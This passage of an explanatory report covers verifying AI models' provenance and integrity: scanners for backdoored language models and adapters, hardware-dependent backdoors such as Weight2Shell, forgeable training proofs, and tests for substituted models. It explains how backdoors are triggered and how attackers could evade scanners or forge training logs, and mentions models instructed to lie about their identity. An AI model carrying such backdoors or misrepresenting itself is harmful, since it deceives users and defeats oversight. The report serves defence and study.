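where p is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose Heron would normally begin a reply about a refund with one of four equally likely words. The entropy is 2 bits. If "copper lantern" raises the probability of "Approved" to 99% and leaves 1% for one other word, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits.

The scanner combines the three signs into a score and keeps the ten best fragments. It then tests whether any of them reliably changes the model's behaviour, and flags the model if one does.

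Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the fixed-phrase models, it did better than two earlier methods, one of which needed the bad behaviour as an input.

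The scanner succeeds partly because the backdoors are imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the bad behaviour about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, and in one case it found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

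Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner may also miss triggers planted as fingerprints, such as the secret string that Larch might use to recognise copies of Heron.

Triggers that depend on meaning are a harder problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model to see whether the trigger would leak. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set the backdoor off.

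The copper lantern seems well suited to Microsoft's scanner because it is a fixed phrase with a fixed result, but Heron is five times the size of the largest model tested. More importantly, Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a small dataset full of poisoned examples. The contractor's examples were scattered through all the text Heron learned from, so Heron may not have memorised them well enough to repeat them.

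### Screening edited models and adapters

A backdoor that someone edits directly into the weights may leave no poisoned text for the model to leak. Tanveer tried a simplified version of Microsoft's leak test on two backdoored copies of Llama 3.2 3B. The copy trained on poisoned data produced the backdoor's target phrase in 31 of 39 samples, but the copy with edited weights never produced its trigger or target.

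Tanveer's own scanner inserts rare and special tokens into typical prompts and checks whether the model responds with something dangerous, such as a request to start a program or download a file. The scanner never carries out these requests. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

In a trial on 22 models, the scanner correctly identified four of the five backdoored ones. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models suspicious, so a hub that quarantined every flagged model would have quarantined all 22. Clean models often react strangely to tokens they seldom saw in training, and the scanner treated this as suspicious.

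The "backdoored" label is much more useful. The scanner didn't give it to any clean model, and it came with evidence an investigator could check, such as a token that made a model output a request to open the calculator. But Tanveer had refined the rules on these models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones. It would probably miss the phrase "copper lantern", because neither word is a rare token.

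Adapters are easier to screen. Tanveer notes that an adapter is a separate component that a user can inspect or remove. It contains only the changes to the model, so the screener doesn't have to find them among billions of other weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a test that examines an adapter's weights without running the model. On 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, it was 97% accurate and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate.

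Security companies are also beginning to work on this. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before a company deploys them. Deskside should screen adapters before anyone merges them into Heron's weights, because after that an adapter's changes are no longer stored separately.

### Five bad models among 226,310

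Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when a hub scans every model. Suppose a hub holds 226,310 models, five of them backdoored, and its scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, or about 2,260 models. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases, it will probably flag four of the five backdoored models. Only about one in 500 flagged models will be backdoored.

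Nobody knows the true number of backdoored models on Hugging Face. The figure of five comes from the malspark scan, described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The scan found malicious files and templates rather than backdoored weights. A 1% false-positive rate across all the repositories in that scan would mean about 32,700 false alarms.

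Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in its test, but that is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

A hub could still handle 2,260 false alarms if each came with a suggested trigger, because software could try the trigger on new questions and dismiss the alarm if it had no effect. Alarms that flag only unusual weights or odd reactions would take far more work to resolve.

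Scanning is more useful to Corvane, which has one model to check. If Corvane initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Deskside's model has a fixed-phrase backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner would raise that to 47%, and a pass would lower it to about 0.12%. An alarm would justify delaying the purchase. A pass would be reassuring about fixed-phrase backdoors but very weak evidence against a backdoor that responds to a topic.

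### Comparing with a trusted copy

All these scanners work without a clean copy of the model to compare against. Detection is much easier when the defender has one. On eight reference prompts, the most likely next token from Tanveer's edited Phi-2 matched the original's at every position, so a test of its ordinary behaviour would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the weights revealed the edit immediately. Tanveer measured how far each row of weights had moved and expressed this as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. Any score over 3 counted as suspicious, and the edited rows reached 226.

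Measuring the differences is useful when the hashes no longer match because somebody has changed the weights for a legitimate reason. But it can't show whether that reason was the only one. Tanveer compared three altered copies of Llama 3.2 3B with the original:

| Altered copy | Highest z-score | Grids of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into the weights | 20.4 | 3 |
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | 14.6 | 196 |
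| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | 196 |

The comparison flagged all three. Deskside could not use these numbers to tell the poisoned copy from the harmless one, although an edit confined to three grids would look odd in a model that someone claimed to have fine-tuned throughout.

Many popular models are altered versions of other models, so a backdoor added at the same time as the other changes would be easy to miss. For example, Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests.

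The trusted copy also has to be free of backdoors. The contractor's backdoor is in Larch's release, so comparing Tam's copy with that release would show no suspicious difference.

Good provenance records help most with backdoors after someone finds the trigger, because investigators can then quickly test old copies of the model to find where the backdoor was introduced. The records won't reveal that a backdoor exists. Suppose a bank notices that every customer who writes "copper lantern" gets a refund. If Deskside has kept the files from each stage, it can try the phrase on its fine-tuned model, on Tam's copy and on Larch's original. If only the fine-tuned model responds, the support tickets are the likely source. If all three respond, the problem began at Larch, which can try the phrase on checkpoints saved during training. If the behaviour appears between two checkpoints, Larch knows which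 stretch of training data to search.

If Tam's copy responds and Larch's original doesn't, Tam may still be innocent, because an attacker can prepare a model to misbehave only after quantization.

### Identical weights on two kinds of hardware

Comparing files assumes that identical weights behave identically. In November 2026, the security company CertiK showed that an attacker can make this assumption fail. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), CertiK connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen and typed "hello Mr Andersen". When the model ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When it ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

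The difference came from extremely small numbers. CertiK took 4,096 values, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰, and doubled them on both machines. The A100 always returned the correct result, 2⁻¹²⁹ or −2⁻¹²⁹, while the Mac always returned zero. This hardly matters in ordinary use, because numbers that small have almost no effect on an answer.

CertiK trained the model to behave differently on the A100 and the Mac. Each hidden unit in Qwen multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate's value is tiny but not zero, the unit can still contribute on the A100, but on the Mac the value becomes zero and the unit shuts off. CertiK taught the model to request the calculator, then trained gates of this kind to suppress the request, which worked only on the A100. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the same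 technique could make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse.

The hardware is in effect part of the trigger, and testers can easily overlook it. If Corvane's outside laboratory runs Deskside's model on NVIDIA chips and Deskside serves it on something else, the laboratory could test the right files and still miss the backdoor. It should use the same kind of processor and the same software as Deskside, since CertiK compared two software backends as well as two chips.

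The calculator opened only because Codex had permission to run commands on the computer. Tanveer makes the same distinction between a model, which can write a request for a tool, and the surrounding software, which decides whether to carry it out. Deskside can use this to limit the damage from a backdoor that no scanner finds. If its software sends every refund above £50 to a member of staff, whatever Heron recommends, a customer who knows about the copper lantern can get at most £50 at a time. A daily limit on each account would stop them from doing it again the same day.

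## Proving how a model was trained and which model is running

Larch's search of its training data for "copper lantern" is useful only if the data on its disks is the data Heron was trained on. Similarly, even months of testing Deskside's model at an outside laboratory are of little use to a bank if Deskside's servers are running a different model. Larch's signature on the released files solves neither problem, because it doesn't show how training produced the files or who is running them now.

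### Signed records of a training run

Software developers already have a standard way to record how they made a program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, specifies what the record should contain, and in-toto supplies the format, which the model-signing tool also uses for its manifests. Heron's record would list the hashes of the finished weight files, the system that ran the training, and the training settings. It would also include the hashes of every input, including the training code, the data and any earlier model that Larch started from.

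SLSA's levels depend on who produces the record and how well they protect it. At level 1 a record exists, but Larch's engineers could have written it themselves. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs. An engineer who secretly trained Heron on extra data could rewrite a level 1 record, but would have to break into the training service to forge a level 3 record.

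Larch should keep such a record, since hashing the data takes very little compute compared with training on it. But if Larch owns the training service, outsiders must still trust Larch's account of what happened. Anyone who doubts Tam's record of a quantized file can repeat the quantization and compare hashes, but this doesn't work for training, because repeating the same training run doesn't produce the same weights.

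### Replaying part of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights, data order and settings. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic built up until the two finished models were about 95% as far apart as two models trained independently. Over a single training step, the difference was only about 0.1% on the same scale.

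Proof-of-learning relies on short stretches of training being repeatable, even though whole runs are not. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the training examples used between checkpoints. It also records hashes of those examples so that it can't substitute others later. To check the training between two checkpoints, a verifier loads the first, trains it on the listed examples, and measures the distance between the result and the second. The check passes if the distance is below a tolerance set in advance.

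One checkpoint of Heron's weights takes 140 gigabytes, so 200 would take 28 terabytes, plus the extra numbers that training software needs to resume a run. Developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes, so they would need much of this storage anyway. Replaying the segments takes a lot of computation, so Jia and colleagues replay only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. They chose these because a forger trying to reach somebody else's finished weights would probably have to make big jumps.

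A thief could also copy Heron, train it for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that Heron's weights were his random starting point. The verifier therefore checks whether the starting weights look random. For the small classifier, this test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing. A developer who openly starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too. Deskside would need Tam's record and Larch's as well as its own. Jia and colleagues multiply the proofs' chances of passing along such a chain, so if each of three honest proofs passes 95% of the time, the whole chain passes only 86% of the time.

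### Forged training logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that needed less computing than training.

In one attack, the thief has Heron's final weights and invents a starting point. He draws a straight line between the two and places his checkpoints along it. Suppose the line is 5 units long and the verifier's tolerance is 0.1. If he divides the line into 100 segments, neighbouring checkpoints are 0.05 apart. He then alters the training examples until training on them hardly moves the model. When the verifier replays a segment, the model ends up about 0.05 from the next checkpoint, so the segment passes even though the thief didn't produce that checkpoint by training.

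The seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped to break it more thoroughly. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that the earlier forgery needed a loose tolerance, which a verifier can avoid by requiring more frequent checkpoints. Their own forgeries worked under many settings and took a fraction as much computation. One weakness was that if the verifier always replays the segments with the largest changes, a forger can produce a few large changes by real training and invent the rest. They concluded that designing a provably secure version requires a better theory of how training works.

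A log can also list the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing the logged examples with others that change the weights in almost the same way, so a replay still succeeds. This would be a serious problem for Larch's search, because an insider who had poisoned Heron might be able to log harmless examples in place of the poisoned ones.

### Tying the run to its data

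In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a fix called proof-of-training-data. Before training, the developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result. This final hash determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If Larch later swapped one example for another, the final hash would change, and the new order would not match the saved checkpoints.

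To check that fit, the verifier uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Training software measures how badly a model predicts a text with a number called the loss. Choi and colleagues define memorisation of a passage as

memorisation = average loss on text the model never saw − loss on the passage

Suppose Heron's average loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.1 on a passage it has just trained on. The difference, 0.1, measures how much it has memorised the passage. In a genuine log, this number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage and then fades, but there is no jump if the developer invented the checkpoint. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data, which takes much less compute than replaying the training.

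With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the original training, plus any needed to replay suspicious segments. In trials on language models with up to a billion weights, the tests detected checkpoints placed along a straight line, logs that joined two separate runs, and cases where a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

Extra data is harder to detect, because a verifier can't test the model's memory of a passage nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount and a replay confirmed the problem. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't spot inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. A few hundred poisoned documents, like those in the Anthropic experiment, would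 be far too few for the method to detect.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either. There, the model learns from scores on its own answers, so the developer can't fix the data in advance. This is a large gap, because developers now commonly finish training language models with reinforcement learning.

The copper lantern would pass because Larch didn't know about the contractor's examples and would honestly declare them with the rest of the training data. Proof-of-training-data would still help once somebody discovered the trigger, because investigators would have good reason to believe they were searching the data Heron was trained on.

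### Random spot-checks

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, deal with the forger who knows which segments the verifier will replay. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a hash tree like Rekor's and publishes the root. Only then does a random draw select the segments to replay. If the trainer invented a share *s* of the segments and the verifier replays *k* of them, the forgery passes with a probability of at most

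(1 − s)ᵏ

If a trainer invents a tenth of the run and the verifier replays ten segments, the forgery has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of passing. It takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. In the trials, between 31% and 49% of such forgeries passed ten replays, depending on the type of model. One passed even though the verifier replayed a segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. That model's training was hard to repeat exactly, so the verifier had set a loose tolerance.

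Replaying random segments of the training is a good way to catch someone who skipped much of it, but not someone who planted a backdoor in one segment. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching a single altered segment at between 1.5% and 12% in their trials.

The replays took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. Most of that computation went into training a reference model, which the verifier uses to set the tolerance and to run a statistical test on the trainer's logs. The statistical test does not seem worth the computation, since the replays alone were at least as accurate as the two checks together.

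The largest model in the study had about 500,000 weights, and Heron has 140,000 times as many. The design also doesn't yet check that the segments join up and end at the submitted model, so a trainer could log one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing hashes would fix this.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier who replays Larch's training has to see the data, which Larch may be unwilling or legally unable to share. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting Larch prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it.

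*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) reports that systems that prove every step of training generally need too much computation to be practical for large language models. Proving that a model gave a particular answer takes much less computation but is still slow. The paper's comparison lists zkLLM, a system designed for models such as the 7-billion-weight Llama, as taking 620 seconds to produce a proof and 2.35 seconds to check it.

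ZKPROV doesn't prove the training steps. Suppose a hospital signs a description of a set of patient records, and a company fine-tunes a model on them. The company calculates how much each weight changed and publishes a commitment, which is a value that hides the changes but prevents the company from altering them later. It derives a list of multipliers from secrets tied to the signed description. For each layer, it multiplies every weight change by its multiplier and adds up the results. The proof shows that the hospital's signature is valid, that the weight changes are the difference between the new model and the old one, and that the sums are correct.

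Namazi and colleagues tested ZKPROV on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 800 medical questions. On a laptop, producing a proof took 0.8 seconds for 8 layers and 1.5 seconds for 32. However, their comparison with other systems lists ZKPROV's proving time as 122 seconds, so its real speed is unclear.

More seriously, none of the proved statements is about training. A company that holds the hospital's signed records could fine-tune the model on something else, do the same sums with the resulting weight changes, and produce a valid proof. The security analysis covers forged signatures and false arithmetic, but this deception involves neither. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with separate proofs of training and of the model's answers. That would fill the gap but bring back much of the computation that ZKPROV avoids.

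### When the customer sees only the answers

No matter how well Larch documents Heron's training, the banks never receive the weights, so Deskside could save money by sending some of the banks' questions to a smaller model. The same problem affects anyone who buys access to a model through a reseller. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite measurements showing that unofficial resellers make false claims about their models at a meaningful scale.

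Asking a model what it is, the simplest check, doesn't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three non-Llama models a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama, and the models usually did. A model's answers also rarely reveal its size or whether anyone has quantized it.

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical check called model equality testing. In the version that Cai and colleagues used, the customer collects answers from the paid service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. For each pair of answers, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

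difference = A + B − 2C

where A is the average count for two answers from the service, B is the average for two from the trusted copy, and C is the average for one of each. If A and B are both 12 and C is 9, the difference is 6. If C is also 12, the difference is zero, as it should be for identical models. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the test shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates.

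Cai and colleagues found that this test often fails to detect quantized substitutes. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. It did better on larger models, except when the service used the substitute for only a fifth of the answers. In that case, it flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest service. Honest services running the same weights can also look different from each other because they use different software.

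Other checks did no better. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished quantized answers from the originals with close to 50% accuracy. Quantization also hardly changed benchmark scores, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a test of general knowledge at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. The probabilities the model gave to each token were the most sensitive evidence, but some services don't reveal them and others reveal only a few.

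Miao and colleagues' newer test is cheaper and is meant to detect cruder substitutions. It repeatedly prompts the model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number, letter or colour. Models choose some answers more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests in total, the test had a high detection rate across 240 substitutions among 16 models. Once they had a fingerprint of the genuine model, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models whose costs they calculated.

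The test calculates a p-value for each question and combines the p-values so that one strong result still shows among several weak ones. For example, if one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005 when all five count equally. A plain average would be about 0.4, which would hide the evidence.

A bank would have trouble using this test on Deskside. Deskside fine-tuned its copy of Heron and gives it instructions about refunds, so the copy's choices may not match those of Larch's original. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings or hidden instructions could make an honest service fail. The bank would do better to take a fingerprint when it first accepts the service and look for later changes. As with the lineage tests, Deskside could still recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model while a cheaper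 one handled customers.

A developer can audit the companies that serve its model more easily than a bank can, because the developer has the original weights. Moonshot AI has published a tool that compares outside vendors' versions of Kimi K2 with its own service, mainly on whether the model calls other software correctly. A vendor with the right weights can fail this comparison because its software is badly configured, so a failure is useful for customers to know about but doesn't prove that the vendor substituted different weights.

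### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation checks the machine rather than the model's answers. Cai and colleagues set up a service that uses trusted execution environments in the main processor and the graphics chip. If Deskside built its chat service the same way, a bank could check it as follows.

1. Deskside starts a protected virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the server can't read or change. The processor measures the core software that starts it, which means computing its hash.
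2. That software checks the disk that holds the operating system and the program that runs the model. The processor's measurement covers the disk's expected hash, so Deskside can't replace the program without changing the measurement.
3. The processor and the graphics chip set up a protected channel, because the model's calculations take place on the graphics chip.
4. The program hashes Deskside's weight files and refuses to run them if the hash isn't the expected one.
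5. The program creates a key pair inside the protected machine. It never lets the private key out.
6. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and ties it to the program's public key. The processor's own signing key has a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
7. The bank checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurement with a published value. It then encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the program's private key can read them.

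The last step stops Deskside from showing the bank a machine that runs the promised model and then sending the bank's questions to a different machine. The bank should also send a random number for the processor to include in the report, so that Deskside can't reuse an old report.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one NVIDIA H100 chip running Llama 3 8B.

| | With protection | Without | Cost |
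|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 99 | 117 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 943 | 971 | 3% |

A busy service handles many requests at once and usually charges by the token, so the 3% loss matters most to Deskside's income. Few customers would notice an extra 11 milliseconds. The test used a small model on a single chip, and Heron would need several chips at full precision, so its overhead could differ.

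### What the bank still has to trust

The bank no longer has to take Deskside's word about the model, but it does have to trust the makers of the processor and the graphics chip. Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, which is a concern because the company under inspection may have the machine in its own building.

The measurement is also only a hash, so it doesn't show whether the program does its job. A program could hash Heron's files, discard them and forward every question to a cheaper service. Cai and colleagues therefore require the program's source code to be public, though the model can stay private. Somebody has to read the code, build it and confirm that the result matches the published measurement, which is much easier if the build is reproducible.

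The bank then needs a weight hash to compare with. If Deskside ran Larch's original files, the bank could use Larch's signed manifest, but nobody outside Deskside has published a hash for its fine-tuned version. For private models, Cai and colleagues suggest checking that the same model name always goes with the same hash. That would reveal a change in the weights, but it wouldn't show that the original model was any good.

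The bank could get more out of attestation by having an independent laboratory test Deskside's files and record their hash. A later attestation report with the same hash would show that the tested model is the one answering customers. The bank should ask for the measurement to include the chat template and hidden instructions. It should also check which hardware the report lists, since CertiK's model behaved differently on different chips.

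Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence than any audit of a model's answers, and I expect banks would ask for it if they could get it.

 Deskside has to agree to it first, though, and needs suitable hardware, while a customer can audit answers without permission.

### A draft standard for the whole chain

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes linking signed records from the training data through to each answer. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard. Its first version, dated 31 March 2026, was set to expire on 2 October 2026, and its cover text says to cite it only as "work in progress".

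The draft defines five records. Each is signed and contains the hash or identifier of the one before.

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | Root of a hash tree covering every document, number of documents and tokens, licences, results of screening for poisoned data |
| Weights | Hash of the weights, number of weights and layers, name of the training run |
| Quantization (optional) | Hashes of both versions, method, name and hash of the quantizing program, rounding errors in each layer |
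| Deployment | Hash of the weights in use, public key for checking answers, report from the hardware |
| Answer | Hashes of the question and answer, time, sequence number, a value that is never reused |

A bank that received a signed answer would look up Deskside's public key, check the signature and reject anything more than about five minutes old. An auditor could follow the records back to the training data. The hash tree would also let Larch prove that a particular document was in the data without revealing the others.

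The signature on an answer is only as trustworthy as the protection of its key. The draft has a field for the hardware's report, but it also allows providers to keep keys in a separate secure device. Such a device would sign a cheaper model's answers just as it would Heron's. Cai and colleagues' design is safer because the program that runs the model creates the key and keeps it inside the protected machine.

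The quantization record has a field for the hash of the quantizing program, which would identify the exact build Tam used. But it has no field for his importance matrix, so an outsider often couldn't rebuild his file. Sharif also recommends rejecting copies with unusually large rounding errors. This could catch clumsy tampering, but not the specially prepared models of Egashira and colleagues, whose rounding errors are normal for the method.

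The draft's strangest omission is a record for fine-tuning, which it mentions as a stage in a model's lifecycle. The weights record also has no field for a parent model. Deskside could therefore sign one record of its support tickets and another of its finished weights, and the chain would be complete under the draft's rules even though neither record would identify Tam, Larch or Heron.

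## Buying a model or the company that holds it

If Deskside's records never mention Tam, Larch or Heron, Corvane inherits that gap when it buys the company. The purchase is also Corvane's best chance to fill in the missing history, because a seller who wants the money has a strong reason to answer questions. Two large deals in 2026 show what the public does and doesn't learn about the models involved.

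### NVIDIA and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, according to NVIDIA's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a scheme for keeping employees, according to secwatch.observer's summary of NVIDIA's filing with the US financial regulator (*NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027*, 2026). Competition authorities and other regulators still have to clear the deal. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that NVIDIA still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027 (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

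*NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026) lists three commitments NVIDIA made in the filing: the platform will stay open, people can still upload and download the models they choose, and other companies' chips will keep working with it. Huang added a fourth, that nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to use the hub. Inside the Suits treats this as Huang's personal promise, although he also made it on NVIDIA's own blog. The distinction seemed to matter when he resigned in November, but EconoTimes reports that he was back in the job on 1 December.

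None of the four commitments concerns the integrity of the files. NVIDIA could honor them all and still lose the records that let a user check a model's past, such as old commits, the hashes of deleted versions, and the logs from the July breach. Huang mentions in his post improving the platform's "reliability, safety, model evaluation", which might include signing, but he promises nothing specific. The merger agreement may well cover records in more detail than an announcement would. NVIDIA has more experience of signing models than most companies, since it signs everything in its own catalogue.

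The change of owner is another reason for Hugging Face to publish a combined hash of its files in an outside log as a baseline, ideally before the deal closes. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of NVIDIA's push into the software that AI developers depend on, and according to Huang, NVIDIA is already the largest contributor of open models to the hub. It will soon store its competitors' models next to its own. A baseline would let those competitors check that their models haven't been altered instead of having to trust NVIDIA, though there is no reason to expect it to tamper with them.

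According to secwatch.observer, the filing also warns investors that governments might restrict open-source models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that strong, cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were adding to that concern in Washington. If a government restricted models by country of origin, the hub would have to work out which of its three million models descend from the restricted ones, and most have no parent model listed.

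### Cursor and the Kimi model

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

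Both companies have acknowledged in writing that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, as the base and says Cursor chose it after testing candidates for coding knowledge and efficiency. Rush repeats this in *A technical report on Composer 2*, on the company's website. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access, through the hosting company Fireworks, as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor had therefore failed to credit a model it was authorized to use.

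SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June to buy Cursor. The $60 billion deal took effect on 14 August, according to Verdict, and Cursor (2026) confirmed it the same day. By then Cursor had released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026).

SpaceX could have learned about Kimi from the news, but a buyer can't count on such reports. Outsiders can't run weight-based lineage tests on a private model, and these users happened to notice a name. The buyer of a company like Cursor would also want to read the partnership agreement, because some commercial licences end or need new consent when the licensee changes ownership, and Moonshot's public statement doesn't give the terms.

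Two companies should each hash the weights they have before they start training together, because it is hard to establish later who brought which weights. SpaceX, for example, said in its June statement that it had already been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### What Corvane can check before it signs

Buyers of software companies routinely scan the seller's code for open-source components, read the licences, and demand warranties (contractual promises about facts). They could reasonably treat model weights the same way. The steps below are a proposal based on existing tools, and acquirers are not known to follow them.

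Corvane should start with an inventory of every weight file, adapter and chat template that Deskside holds, with the hash of each and the service that uses it. Corvane's own engineers should compute the hashes on the production servers, since a list from Deskside might leave out embarrassing files. At the disk speed Kliukovkin measured, a 40-gigabyte file takes about six minutes to hash. If Deskside still has its original download, the hash will match the one on Tam's page and cast doubt on the claim that the model was "developed in-house".

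If Deskside did delete it, Corvane can run a lineage test against Heron and other popular models. Deskside's fine-tuning was light, so a test on the weights should identify the parent. Composer 2 would be a harder case, because Cursor used about three times as much computing to train it as had gone into the base model. The tests have recognised models after heavy retraining, but a negative result on such a model would be less reliable.

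A seller who really trained a large model will also have paid for it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training Heron's 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is 4.4 million chip-hours, or about $9 million at $2 an hour. If Deskside's claim is true, it should have invoices for about that much. Corvane can ask the cloud company to confirm them, much as Gilead's investigators asked a distributor about its customers. The cloud company's accounts would be harder for Deskside to forge than its own training logs.

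Corvane should ask for the support tickets, settings and any checkpoints from Deskside's fine-tuning, and rerun a short stretch of that training. It should also have an independent laboratory test the exact files from the inventory on the hardware Deskside uses.

Access logs are worth checking because they may show that the engineer who left copied the whole weights folder in his last week, though a clean log doesn't rule that out. If Corvane buys only the weights and Deskside stays in business, Deskside can't prove that it deleted its own copy.

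Corvane should ask Deskside to warrant that it made the file, identified by its hash, from Tam's copy of Heron, using listed data, and from no other model. That statement is specific enough to be true or false, so Deskside's managers will probably check it before they sign. A warranty that "the model is proprietary" is close to useless. Corvane should also hold back part of the price for a year or more, as is common in company sales, because a warranty is worth little once the sellers have spent the money. On backdoors, Deskside can honestly promise only that it doesn't know of any.

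### Closing day and after

Months can pass between signing and closing, and Deskside will probably retrain its model in that time, so the contract should include the original list of hashes and require a signed entry for every later change. At closing, Corvane hashes every file again, and each one should either match the list or have an entry that explains the difference.

Signing keys need more care than the rest of the handover. If Deskside gives Corvane its private key, Corvane can't know who else has a copy. It would be safer for Corvane to create a new key and for Deskside to sign a final statement with the old one, naming the new key and listing the hashes of every release so far. Both companies then log the statement publicly and retire the old key. Anyone who later finds a release signed with the old key but missing from the list should reject it.

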